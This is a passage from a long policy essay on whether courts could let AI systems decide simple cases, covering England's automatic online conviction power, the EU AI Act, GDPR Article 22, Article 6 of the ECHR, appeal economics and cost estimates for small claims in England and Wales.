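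A magistrates' court can set the conviction aside if it appears unjust. The defendant or the prosecutor can apply, or the court can act without an application, and the Act sets no deadline. A single magistrate can grant an application, but one who is inclined to refuse must pass it to a larger bench, where both sides can attend and argue. Refusing therefore requires more magistrates than granting, which is sensible when no human made the first decision. If the conviction is set aside, the charge remains, so the passenger could then plead not guilty.

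The court can also replace an unjust penalty with any sentence that it could have given after an early guilty plea. That sentence could presumably be higher than the original penalty, since prosecutors can apply too. The power to cancel convictions may also matter for people who never pleaded, because the Act treats a plea that appears to come from the defendant as hers. If a relative accepts in her name, she has to ask the court to cancel the conviction.

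### A power that ministers haven't used

In a 2016 consultation, 20% of respondents opposed the idea, some because no judge would be involved and others because they thought defendants should be heard in court. In its *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review Courts Bill* (2021), the charity Transform Justice doubted that defendants would have the information or legal understanding to give up a public hearing knowingly, and expected disabled defendants to suffer discrimination. The campaign group Fair Trials (2022) objected that courts would have no involvement in the cases.

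The ministry answered that these cases already got very little attention, because a single magistrate would otherwise decide them from the documents, without a hearing. That is a fair point about time, but a magistrate who spends a minute on a file can still stop when something looks wrong.

Nobody could say how often that happens. England had introduced online convictions for some motoring offences in 2015, but opponents of the bill complained that the government had published no figures on how many people used the system or how they pleaded, according to Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021). The ministry promised to publish how many defendants took up the offer under the new procedure and how many changed their minds, but those figures wouldn't show how many innocent people had pleaded guilty.

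The new sections of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* came into force on 7 November 2023, but they have no effect until regulations name the offences. Ministers put draft regulations before Parliament on 4 December and withdrew them on 23 January 2024. UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023) records the withdrawal but gives no reason. This is a guess, but money may have played a part, since the ministry expected to lose £168,000 in income at first and to save money only as it added more offences.

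According to McHugh's practice note for lawyers, *Single Justice Procedure and Automatic Online Conviction and Penalty*, the regulations still didn't exist in May 2026. The government responded to a large review of the criminal courts in October. The Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) announces video hearings and case coordinators but doesn't mention automatic convictions. The review had recommended AI to reduce delays but not to replace human judgement, according to Szaniszlo's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*. As of December 2026, the power is therefore law but almost certainly not in use.

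At least one senior judge would go further. The High Court judge Joanna Smith told a London conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for using AI to decide simple cases such as traffic or parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases*). In a parking dispute, the driver may say that the sign was hidden or the machine was broken, and somebody has to decide whether that is true. The 2022 Act wouldn't cover this, because it applies only to people who don't contest the case. The judiciary's October position statement also weighs against using AI to decide such cases.

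### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to how much harm they could do. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* explains that the Act classes AI for the administration of justice as high-risk. This class covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so a European version of the American Arbitration Association's service could fall within it. The class excludes software that only anonymises judgments.

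High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records and build the system so that people can oversee it. A court that uses one must assign people to oversee it who have the training and authority to do so and can override its output.

The EU AI Act's best-known sentence on judges is in recital 61, in the introduction: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help judges interpret EU law, but they don't create duties on their own. None of the binding articles contains this sentence, and the Act's list of banned practices doesn't include AI judges.

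The article on human oversight doesn't clearly forbid AI-only decisions either. It requires that people be able to step in, but not that somebody approve every decision. The drafters did require approval when a system identifies someone remotely from their face, where two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but they wrote no such rule for judgments.

But the high-risk class covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, which suggests that the drafters did not plan for systems that replace one. A court would probably read the oversight article in light of recital 61. A government that introduced AI-only decisions would therefore have a weak but not hopeless case under the Act.

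These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them for this class.

The Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably does not cover Germany's automatic payment orders. A language model that summarises a contract for a careful judge, however, may be high-risk. The distinction makes some sense, because a lawyer can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do. But fixed rules can still cause harm, as they did in the Australian and Michigan schemes.

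The Kerala High Court in India issued a much blunter rule in July 2025. Its policy for the state's district courts forbids using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. This bans AI-only decisions as well as AI drafts that reach a result before the judge does.

### The data protection rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to fixed rules and AI alike. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A judgment for £7,000 has legal effects, so an AI-only decision would need one of three exceptions:

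- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and whoever is deciding.
- The person has given explicit consent.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.

Only the exception for decisions authorised by law suits a court. A court has no contract with the people it judges, and a defendant doesn't consent freely if refusing leads to a worse procedure. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the GDPR guarantees people the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the GDPR mostly leaves the safeguards to the legislature. A parliament could therefore permit AI-only decisions if it also provided real protection, most obviously a right to a rehearing by a human. Criminal courts come under a separate directive, which has a similar rule and always requires a right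 to human intervention.

Article 22 protects only people. If the consultant worked for herself and her £7,000 claim came before an AI system in an EU country, she could rely on Article 22, but the company she was suing could not. It would be odd for only one side to have the right to have a human decide, so a sensible law would cover both.

"Solely" is the word that matters most for AI-drafted decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores, made an automated decision when it produced a score that a bank relied on heavily. SCHUFA had argued that only the banks made decisions, because they chose whom to lend to. By the court's reasoning, an AI draft that a judge signs without reading might also count as solely automated, though the losing party could rarely prove that the judge hadn't read it.

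In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the original Article 22 with a looser rule. The new rule generally permits significant automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene, but it is stricter about sensitive data such as health records. Data protection law would therefore be a smaller obstacle to AI-only decisions in England than in the EU.

### Whether a fair trial requires a human judge

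Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the UK. It guarantees a fair and public hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court decides someone's civil rights or a criminal charge, but it doesn't use the word "human".

Farooqui (2026), in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, argues that the requirement that a judge be human was too obvious to write down in 1950. He draws on Marcin Górski, who thinks an AI system can never be independent because others design and control it. He also draws on Zou and Lefley, who base a right to a human judge on human dignity. They think that a court must let people be heard by someone who can understand them in order to respect them. Farooqui adds that a court has to genuinely consider each side's arguments, which he thinks would be difficult for a machine.

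Article 6 lists qualities a tribunal must have, and an AI system backed by a human court could have them. One of these, independence, depends partly on who controls the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* warns that a programmer could change the outcome of a case with a small change to the data. That would be intolerable if the programmer worked for a ministry that was fighting a benefits appeal. If judges controlled the model and its instructions, and published every change, the objection would be much weaker, though the court would still depend on the company that trained the model.

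The same article argues that robot judges could breach the Convention's duty to give reasons. It cites Article 45, which governs the European Court of Human Rights' own judgments, but national courts owe reasons under Article 6. That duty is flexible. The European Court has accepted jury verdicts without reasons, as long as the accused can understand from the rest of the trial why they were convicted. A language model can write more than a jury does, but its reasons may not reflect how it reached the result.

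The European Court of Human Rights has never considered an AI judge, but several of its rulings are relevant. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a German authority had fined a driver who hit a parked car. The court accepted that officials may punish minor offences if the person can then take the decision to a tribunal that meets all of Article 6. The officials themselves needn't be independent. If a traffic office can make the first decision, software probably could too, provided that a human court then considers the whole case. Other rulings require the tribunal to have "full jurisdiction", which broadly means that it can decide the facts as well as the law. An appeal limited to points of law would probably be too narrow.

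But in *De Cubber v. Belgium*, decided the same year, the court held that a later appeal did not excuse a fault in an ordinary criminal court. One of the trial judges had earlier investigated the defendant, and Article 6 applied in full from the first hearing. A state might therefore be allowed to have an agency's AI system issue parking fines, with a full hearing for anyone who objects, but not to use the same system as a judge. The distinction matters because people who go before a court are entitled to expect that it meets the standards of one.

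A 2020 Strasbourg ruling on judicial appointments in Iceland helps Farooqui's side more than anything in the text of Article 6. The court held that a "tribunal" consists of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. GPT-5 might be technically competent in some areas of law, but it's hard to say what moral integrity would mean for a model. The judges were thinking about political favouritism, not machines, but to accept an AI system as a tribunal, they would have to explain why this definition doesn't exclude it.

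Based on these authorities, an AI-only decision by a court would probably breach Article 6 unless both sides had knowingly agreed to it. An automated first decision made outside the court, with an easy route to a full human hearing, is much more likely to comply.

People who call for a human judge ask for different things. Europe's bar associations want one guaranteed "at all stages of the proceedings", which would rule out AI-only first decisions. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on judicial independence, wrote in 2025 that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge". A system with human review on request could satisfy that. Farooqui would accept final decisions that human judges either make or "superintend", which could mean anything from rehearing a case in full to briefly checking a sample of decisions.

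Automatic online conviction raises a different question because the defendant gives up her trial. Lord Wolfson stated that the 2022 legislation was compatible with the Convention, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill*, and another minister said the same of the draft regulations. These statements are ministers' opinions rather than court rulings. In a 2014 case about plea bargaining in Georgia, the European Court of Human Rights required that the defendant accept the bargain freely and with full knowledge of the consequences, and that a court review it sufficiently. The passenger with the broken ticket machine accepts freely but hardly with full knowledge, and a court would look at her case only if she later learned about the defence and applied to set the conviction aside. The European Court might well require less when the penalty is a small fine.

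### Who may decide, and who answers for it

Eugene Volokh's proposal for blind contests between AI and human judges rests on a broader argument in his *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that we should judge an AI system by its output because that is how we judge people, whose thinking we can't see either. If a system's opinions persuade expert readers at least as well as those of ordinary judges, he sees no good reason to reject it for how it works.

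This is a strong argument against people whose only objection is that machines don't really think, but it is weaker on questions of fact. Expert readers comparing two well-written opinions can't tell which is right about whether the company's manager sent her email unless they check the evidence. Language models are also very good at writing persuasively, so a test based on persuasion may overstate how well they decide cases.

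Judge Roy Ferguson, who hears private family and civil cases, told the ABA Journal that AI would lose such a contest on credibility, empathy and mercy. He also asked an AI system whether anyone in the justice system should rely on AI, and it answered no. That answer is very weak evidence, since another prompt or model might well have produced a yes. His prediction about credibility is more serious, and a contest with live witnesses could test it.

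Other critics would reject AI judges even if they outperformed human ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, is a leading defence of this view. In a democracy, they argue, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be tried too, and knows what that would mean. An AI system can't change places with a defendant, and greater accuracy doesn't make up for that.

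The argument is most convincing when a court punishes someone. It is weaker for an unpaid invoice, and weaker still when both parties are companies. Few judges will ever be in the position of many people they judge, such as those who claim unemployment benefits or borrow from a payday lender. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the possibility of swapping places matters even if it is unlikely, because it expresses that judge and defendant are equals. Whether expressing this equality is worth more mistakes is a question of values. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), thinks it usually isn't. Despite the title, he rejects a general right to a human decision and argues that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine.

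According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge wrote reasons for their particular case and can defend them. He argues that an AI system can't provide such reasons, however accurate it is, because its output reflects correlations. The theory explains why the Quebec court annulled an award that may have been right in law. But English default judgments, German payment orders and jury verdicts all bind people without any judge's reasons. De Oliveira would have to call these illegitimate too, or explain why the parties' silence or the jurors' presence makes up for the missing reasons.

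His demand that somebody be able to defend the decision is harder to answer. When a judge gets a case wrong, the loser can name the person who made the mistake. That was much harder with MiDAS. A law that allowed AI-only decisions could reduce this problem by giving one named senior judge the job of approving the system and publishing its error rate, and the power to switch it off. But that judge would still have to read the consultant's file to tell her why she lost.

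## Appeals from a first decision that no judge made

The consultant could get that explanation by asking a judge for a fresh hearing. Which losing parties ask for one determines how much work AI-only decisions would save and how many errors would go uncorrected. No court seems to have tried this with an AI system, so the nearest evidence comes from American courts that send some lawsuits to a lawyer first.

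### Court-annexed arbitration

Pennsylvania's state courts began using court-annexed arbitration in 1952, and some federal courts followed in 1978. Unlike ordinary arbitration, it usually doesn't need the parties' consent. The court sends certain claims for money to one or three local lawyers, who hold a hearing with relaxed rules of evidence and make an award. Either side then has a few weeks to demand a fresh hearing. If neither does, the award becomes the court's judgment.

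Meierhoefer (1990), in *Court-Annexed Arbitration in Ten District Courts*, evaluated the federal programmes for the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the federal courts. In eight of the ten courts, more than half of the arbitration hearings led to a demand for a fresh one, but very few cases reached trial. These are five of the courts:

| Federal court | Cases with an arbitration hearing | Hearings followed by a demand | Closed cases that reached trial |
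|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern New York | 14% | 46% | under 1% |
| Northern California | 14% | 49% | 1% |
| Eastern Pennsylvania | 17% | 62% | 3% |
| Middle North Carolina | 26% | 70% | 4% |
| Western Michigan | 43% | 74% | 2% |

Even after a demand, only about 7% of cases went to trial in Western Michigan and about 30% in Eastern Pennsylvania, the highest share of the ten. Most of the others presumably settled. In the federal courts, 57% of lawyers in cases with a demand called the award a useful starting point for negotiations. In Arizona's state courts, by contrast, 61% of lawyers who had demanded a fresh hearing thought the award contributed nothing to settlement (Wissler and Dauber, 2007, *Court-Connected Arbitration in the Superior Court of Arizona*).

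The low trial rates don't prove that arbitration prevented trials, because only 2–6% of all civil cases in the ten federal courts reached trial anyway. The Middle District of North Carolina assigned cases to arbitration at random, which allows a better comparison. *Arbitrating High-stakes Cases* (Lind, 1990), a RAND study, found that arbitration cut the parties' costs by about 20% but had no overall effect on how long cases took and no apparent effect on who won. Trial rates didn't differ significantly either, though the groups were too small to reveal a modest fall. In Arizona, Wissler and Dauber concluded that arbitration hearings had mostly replaced settlements, not trials. By the time they wrote, seven federal districts had dropped their programmes.

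### Fair hearings that people still challenged

In Meierhoefer's survey, 81% of parties whose cases had a hearing called the arbitration process fair, including 58% of those who were unhappy with the outcome. Half said they would choose arbitration over a judge or jury. These figures may be too high, because the researchers often had to get parties' addresses from their lawyers, who could refuse. But in Middle North Carolina, parties the court sent to arbitration at random also rated their experience as fairer than the comparison group did.

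High fairness ratings didn't prevent challenges. Only one side has to demand a fresh hearing, so if 60% of hearings led to a demand, as few as 30% of the parties could have made one, which is still more than the 19% who called the hearing unfair. Some people must have challenged a decision after a hearing they considered fair, perhaps because they wanted more money or a stronger negotiating position. A court that introduced AI-only decisions therefore couldn't predict its appeal rate from fairness ratings alone.

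Parties cared a lot about being heard and about whether the arbitrator had prepared. Among those who felt they had a good opportunity to tell their story, 92% found the hearing fair, compared with 32% of those who didn't. The figures were 94% for a prepared arbitrator and 41% for an unprepared one. An AI system could probably do well on preparation, since it can read the whole file every time. It is less certain that people would feel they had told it their story.

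The federal courts tried to discourage weak demands for a fresh hearing by charging the arbitrators' fees, which ranged from $75 to $500, to any party who demanded one and did no better at trial. Meierhoefer found no sign that this worked. Courts with higher fees had proportionally more demands, and requiring payment in advance had no detectable effect. This isn't surprising, because claims could be worth as much as $150,000 in some courts and a trial cost far more than the fee.

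Arizona's penalty is much harsher. Someone who demands a fresh hearing and doesn't improve the result by at least 25% must pay the other side's costs and reasonable lawyers' fees for the new trial. In most Arizona counties, Wissler and Dauber found demands after 17–33% of awards, compared with 22–78% in studies of other programmes. The penalty may have reduced demands, but the Arizona records probably missed some, and most other programmes had penalties too. The penalty also discourages people from correcting moderate mistakes. A claimant who received $8,000 but deserved $9,500 could win that amount at the new trial and still have to pay the other side's lawyers.

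### How far the American results apply to AI

In court-annexed arbitration, as in AI-only decisions with a right to a fresh hearing, a first decision that no judge made binds both sides unless one of them objects. But the parties in these programmes were very different from those in a typical small claims court. In Meierhoefer's survey, 98% of the parties had lawyers and only 30% were private individuals. Parties with lawyers were much less likely than a tenant or benefit claimant without one to miss the deadline for objecting because nobody had told them about it.

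A federal trial is also so expensive that both sides have good reason to settle, even after one of them has demanded it. In the consultant's £7,000 claim, a fresh hearing would take an hour or two and neither side would need a lawyer. A small claims court might get fewer demands than the federal courts did, but a much larger share of them could end in a hearing. The American trial rate of 4% or less is therefore a poor guide to how many hearings judges would have to hold.

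The arbitrators were also human lawyers who met the parties. People tend to rate an AI judge as less fair than a human one, so they might challenge its decisions more often, but they might challenge them less often if the AI system gave clearer reasons. There seems to be no published comparison of appeal rates for automated and human decisions in similar cases. Sargeant found no UK study that could provide one. A court that assigned small claims at random, as suggested earlier, could compare the rates using its own records.

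### Using what the loser knows

Even if we knew the appeal rate, we would also need to know who was appealing. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals are valuable because litigants know about mistakes that a higher court doesn't. The company's manager, for example, knows whether she emailed her complaint. If litigants appeal when they lost because of a mistake, and otherwise don't, the higher court can correct errors without rehearing every case.

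This depends on the price of an appeal. Suppose a loser has an amount $A$ at stake and an appeal costs $c$. A party that lost wrongly has a chance $p_w$ of winning the appeal, and a party that lost rightly has a smaller chance $p_r$. Only the wronged party gains by appealing if

$$p_r A < c < p_w A$$

The court can charge a fee if appeals are so cheap that everybody gains by trying one, or subsidise them if they are so expensive that even wronged parties give up. *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (Shavell, online 2009) discusses this condition on the cost of appealing.

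For example, suppose a wronged party has an 80% chance of winning an appeal, anyone else who lost has a 5% chance, and the fee is the only cost. With £7,000 at stake, an appeal is worth £5,600 on average to a wronged party and £350 to anyone else, so a £500 fee would deter only people who had rightly lost. But with £300 at stake, the same fee would deter everyone, because an appeal would be worth only £240 on average even to a wronged party.

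Refunding the fee to successful appellants fixes this. A wronged party then has a 20% chance of losing the £500, so the fee costs them £100 on average and an appeal over £300 is still worthwhile. Anyone else would lose £475 on average, so an appeal would not be worthwhile in either case. The wronged party still has to find £500 in advance, which may be impossible for someone who has just lost benefits.

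Edward Schwartz objected in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (online 2009) that this separation can't last. If only wronged parties appealed, a sensible judge would realise that every appeal was justified and could allow them all without reading them. Then everybody who lost would appeal. Shavell's model avoids the problem by assuming that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Judges are supposed to behave that way, and the assumption may be fairly realistic.

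Real appeals don't separate people with good grounds from people without them nearly so well, though. About three-quarters of US appeals fail (Shavell 2010, *On the Design of the Appeals Process*). In Pittsburgh's court-annexed arbitration, both plaintiffs and defendants who appealed improved their position only about 25% of the time (Adler, Hensler and colleagues 1983, *Simple Justice*). Some of the unsuccessful appellants may have been right, but many probably weren't.

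### When the wrong people appeal

Shavell's argument can hold even if some people misjudge their chances, but only if wronged parties are more likely to appeal than others. Distrust of AI could reduce that difference. Suppose the company rightly lost, but its manager believes that the AI system's decisions are little better than guesses. She might think she has a 50% chance before a judge when her real chance is 5%. With £7,000 at stake, even a refundable fee of several thousand pounds wouldn't deter her. Wronged parties who distrust the system would appeal too, so judges might find more errors, but they would have to search for them among many more hopeless cases.

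Poverty has the opposite effect, because it stops people from appealing even when they know the decision is wrong. A system that makes more mistakes about poor people could therefore have a reassuringly low appeal rate. Some people don't know they have a case, like the borrowers in Estonia who didn't contest payment orders because they didn't know about the lender's duties. Appeals can't reveal errors in their cases, because the theory relies on information they don't have.

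People who never learn of a decision can't appeal it, as happened to some of those whom MiDAS accused of fraud. This is worse than a general fall in appeals if decisions sent to bad addresses are also more likely to be wrong. Someone who has moved may miss the original claim, lose because she sent no evidence, and then miss the decision too. The people who do appeal would then mostly be those who had taken part in the original case and whose evidence the AI system had already considered.

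Appeal rates also depend on which side loses. In *Medical Malpractice on Appeal*, Lee and Waters found that losing defendants in US malpractice cases appealed 26% of the time, more than twice as often as losing plaintiffs. In Arizona, lawyers reported that the defence had made 62% of the demands for a fresh hearing. If an AI system found for claimants more often than judges do, more of the losers would be defendants, so its decisions could be appealed more often even if they were just as accurate.

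### Two courts with 10,000 cases

A hypothetical example shows how the usual court statistics could mislead. A human court and an AI court each decide 10,000 cases, and each case has one loser. The human court gets 10% of its decisions wrong and the AI court gets 5% wrong. Losers are more willing to appeal the AI court's decisions, whether or not those decisions are wrong. In both courts, 80% of justified appeals succeed and all other appeals fail.

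The table also includes a second AI court that gets 20% of its decisions wrong. Its mistakes mainly affect people who don't understand the decision or never receive it, so people who wrongly lose appeal less often than other losers.

| | Human court | AI court | Worse AI court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wronged losers who appeal | 200 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 200 (10%) |
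| Other losers who appeal | 270 (3%) | 1,425 (15%) | 1,425 (18%) |
| Total appeals | 470 | 1,625 | 1,625 |
| Decisions changed | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Appeal rate | 4.7% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Overturn rate | 34% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Errors left after appeals | 840 | 340 | 1,840 |

Neither the appeal rate nor the overturn rate shows how many errors a court leaves. Losers in the human court appeal less than a third as often as losers in the AI court, yet the human court leaves more errors. The AI court has the lower overturn rate, with judges changing fewer than one in ten of the decisions they review, but the worse AI court has exactly the same appeal and overturn rates and leaves more than five times as many errors. To tell the two AI courts apart, somebody has to examine cases that nobody appealed.

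The appeal rates in this example are guesses and, judging by the American programmes, could be much too low. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that appeal judges never change a right decision to a wrong one. If they wrongly overturned 10% of the correct decisions they reviewed, they would create about 143 new errors in the AI court while correcting 160 old ones, so appeals would barely reduce the number of errors. In the human court, they would create only 27 new errors, because far fewer people with bad cases appeal. A fresh hearing before a judge who is less accurate than the AI system could therefore be popular but do little to improve accuracy.

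### Which errors each kind of review would miss

A fresh hearing on request can correct mistakes of both fact and law. The manager could bring her laptop, show the judge her sent folder and answer questions. But it doesn't help people who never ask for one. In the better AI court above, 300 of the 500 people who wrongly lose never appeal, and the hearings don't help another 40. Each hearing also settles only one case, as the Robodebt appeals did, so other people hurt by the same mistake get no help unless the court looks for them.

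Requiring permission to appeal would save judges time, because a judge would first read the papers and turn away cases that seemed hopeless. Shavell gives an example in which a full appeal costs $100,000 in total, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a successful appeal is worth $250,000 to society. If an appellant has a 25% chance of winning, a full appeal isn't worth its cost, because the expected benefit is only $62,500. Shavell assumes that a preliminary review will show the appellant's real chance to be either 10% or 90%. About 19% of these cases turn out to have the 90% chance, and hearing each one produces a net gain of $125,000. The average gain is about $23,000 per case reviewed, slightly more than the review costs. If the initial chance is 15%, the average gain falls to about $8,000 and even the review isn't worthwhile.

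Shavell would let appellants choose between asking for permission and going straight to a full appeal, because they know the most about their own chances. He doesn't discuss AI, and his proposal fits an AI court less well because many people who lose would have no lawyer to tell them whether their chance of winning was 25% or 75%. A preliminary review could also miss mistakes that don't show in the papers. If the AI system wrote a convincing but wrong explanation of why the manager never sent the email, a judge who read only that explanation might refuse permission.

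Shavell's basic model also gives no value to an appeal that leaves the decision unchanged. That is reasonable when a judge has already heard the case, but less so when no human has. Some losers may accept the result only after a judge has confirmed it, and they might not be satisfied if the judge spends only a few minutes reading the case.

Fees screen out some people with weak cases, but they also screen out wronged people who are short of money or whose claims are small. Courts can reduce this harm by refunding successful appellants and waiving fees for people in hardship, as Arizona's courts may do with their penalty. Even then, a fee can deter cautious people as well as people who are wrong, though in the federal courts it didn't seem to deter anyone.

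Having judges audit a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody appealed, would find some of the errors that appeals miss. The judges would decide each case again without seeing the AI system's answer, so that they don't simply adopt it. If a court that gets 5% of its decisions wrong audited 400 of its 10,000 cases, it would expect to find about 20 errors and could estimate its error rate at roughly 3–7%. The same audit of the worse AI court would find about 80 errors, enough to show that its error rate was much higher.

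Finding 20 of the 500 errors does little to help the other 480 people, unless the errors have a common cause. AI errors often will, because one system decides every case. If it makes the same mistake in 200 of the 10,000 cases, a random sample of 400 is almost certain to include at least one of them, and the court can then search for the rest. The chance falls to about 55% if the mistake affects only 20 cases, and to less than 20% if it affects five, so finding rare mistakes still depends on somebody complaining.

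An audit also can't find evidence that nobody filed. If the manager ignored the claim, a judge who reads only the consultant's papers may award the full £7,000, just as the AI system did. To catch these errors, the court would have to contact some of the losing parties who never responded, check that the letters had reached them and ask for their side. This would make each audited case more expensive, but without it the audit would miss the same people the appeal system is most likely to miss.

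Review by a second AI system could cover every case, including those where nobody complains. It would catch errors that only one of the systems makes, but it would miss shared ones. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test on split appeals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed often enough to imply that each repeated more than three-quarters of the other's errors. Those are old models and unusually hard cases, so the overlap might be smaller in routine claims. A second system would also work from the same file, so it couldn't detect that a letter had gone to the wrong address.

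Letting the second system overturn decisions by itself would be risky, since it might be the one that was wrong. The court could instead send a case to a judge whenever the two systems disagreed, even if neither party had appealed. It should then take much of its random audit from cases where they agreed, because those cases would include any mistakes the systems shared.

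## What a court could save and what the savings could pay for

A court with AI-only decisions would save money by skipping the first hearing, but it would lose part of that saving because fresh hearings, audits and referrals all take judges' time. The net saving depends on what a case costs now, and England and Wales publish enough figures for a rough estimate.

### What a case costs in England and Wales

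HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, spent £3.05 billion in the year to March 2026. Most of the figures below come from its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). A sitting day is a day a judge or magistrates spend on cases, including paperwork. The Law Gazette reported the small claims wait, which is for April to June 2026.

| Court | Sitting days | Cases completed | Cases per day | Backlog or wait |
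|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown Court | 110,000 | 116,000 | 1.1 | Over 80,000 open cases |
| Magistrates' courts | 116,000 | 1.4 million | 12 | Over 370,000 open cases |
| Family Court | 99,000 | 541,000 | 5.5 | 35 weeks for private cases |
| Tribunals | 127,000 | 301,000 | 2.4 | 56 weeks for immigration appeals |
| Civil courts | 75,000 | 283,000 (defended) | 3.8 | 41 weeks for small claims |

These averages cover cases that take very different amounts of time. The Family Court's total includes divorce and probate, which often need little judging. Half of the magistrates' backlog is single justice cases, which rarely need a courtroom hearing. Handing such cases to AI would free less time per case than the averages.

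The same is true of most civil claims. People and companies brought 1.94 million County Court claims in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Defendants contested 279,000 of them, and only 54,000 went to trial. Of those trials, 41,000 were small claims, which are usually worth up to £10,000. The courts also entered 1.12 million default judgments, but these involve hardly any judging, so the main opportunity for savings is in the small claims trials, about 2% of all claims.

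A sitting day cost £2,326 in 2023–24, including the judge, the building and extras such as interpreters, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Increasing the use of mediation in the civil justice system* (2023). The ministry's figures imply that small claims take up about 16,000 days a year, which works out at 2.6 trials a day, or roughly £900 a trial. This estimate combines figures from different years, and judges' pay has risen since, so it could easily be off by a couple of hundred pounds.

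The cost of trying larger claims is harder to estimate. If their 13,000 trials took up all the other civil sitting days, they would average 4.5 days and about £10,500 each. The true cost is presumably lower, because judges also spend those days on evictions, applications and preparatory hearings. Even so, trying a larger claim probably costs several times as much as trying a small one.

There seems to be no published figure for how many small claims a judge could fairly decide on documents alone. A quarter, or about 10,000 trials a year, seems a reasonable assumption. It may be too high, because compulsory mediation may already be removing some of the easiest cases. Small money claims now go to mediation first, and 30% of the 69,000 sessions held in 2025–26 ended in a settlement.

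### The saving per case

Let $H$ be the full cost of a case that a human decides, including any later appeals. Let $m$ be the cost of an AI decision with monitoring, and $a$ the share of AI decisions after which somebody demands a fresh human hearing. Without AI, the court pays $H$ for each case. With AI, it pays $m$ for every case and then $H$ as well for the share $a$. The saving per transferred case is

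$$H - (m + aH) = H(1 - a) - m$$

If $H$ is 110, $m$ is 10 and $a$ is 0.4, the court saves 56 per case, or about half. The saving disappears when $a$ reaches 0.91. The last column in this table shows how much filings would have to grow to use up the saving if AI made the first decision in every case.

| Share demanding a fresh hearing | Cost per case with AI | Saving per case | Growth in filings that cancels the saving |
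|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 89 | 424% |
| 40% | 54 | 56 | 104% |
| 70% | 87 | 23 | 26% |
| 90% | 109 | 1 | 1% |

The 40% is a guess, but it falls within the range of 17–78% that researchers have found in American court-annexed arbitration.

The formula is somewhat optimistic because it uses the average cost of a case for those that come back, and people probably demand hearings more often in difficult cases. If the returning cases cost 50% more than average, the saving falls from 56 to 34. The cases that a court can decide on documents may also be cheaper than average. If having a judge decide them costs only 55, the saving is 23. A court would therefore get a better estimate by using the cost of the cases it plans to transfer instead of its overall average.

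For English small claims, $H$ is about £900. The cost of a monitored AI decision, $m$, is much less certain, because no court has run such a system and published its accounts. Running the model is probably the cheapest part. If judges re-decided a random 400 of the 10,000 cases as an audit, that would add £36 to the cost of each case. Another £44 for software, staff and tracing people who haven't replied would bring $m$ to £80. If $a$ is 0.4, the court would save £460 per case, or £4.6 million a year.

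The £44 would also have to pay for correcting mistakes. In November 2025, a software fault in the immigration tribunal's case system stopped it from processing fee waivers. The tribunal may have wrongly thrown out up to 95 appeals for non-payment before HMCTS reinstated them. That fault was fairly simple and had an obvious remedy. Reopening several hundred cases in which an AI system had misread a contract clause would cost far more.

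One bad contract could also use up much of a year's savings. HMCTS paid £2.6 million, more than half of the £4.6 million annual saving, to leave a contract for a video hearings project it had abandoned over technical problems.

### Cheaper lawsuits, and more of them

In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, predicts that AI will cause a boom in litigation. He starts from the number of disputes that never reach a court. One study he cites estimates that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year, while state courts handle roughly 100 million cases.

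Cost is the obvious reason people don't bring claims, since a common dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370. But many people never even ask about the price. Arbel describes a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid her $300. Someone in her position may feel "stiffed" without realising that she has a legal claim against a particular person. A chatbot can explain that and help her write the claim. Arbel thinks civil litigation could double as a result.

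His main worry is how courts would react. When judges have had more cases than they had time for, they and legislatures have often raised fees, demanded more detail in a claim, or narrowed the right itself. He calls these measures "legal thermostats". People who can finally afford to sue might then find that their right to do so has been narrowed. Some of these measures may also stop working. Requiring a detailed claim discourages weak cases partly because writing one takes effort, and AI removes most of that effort.

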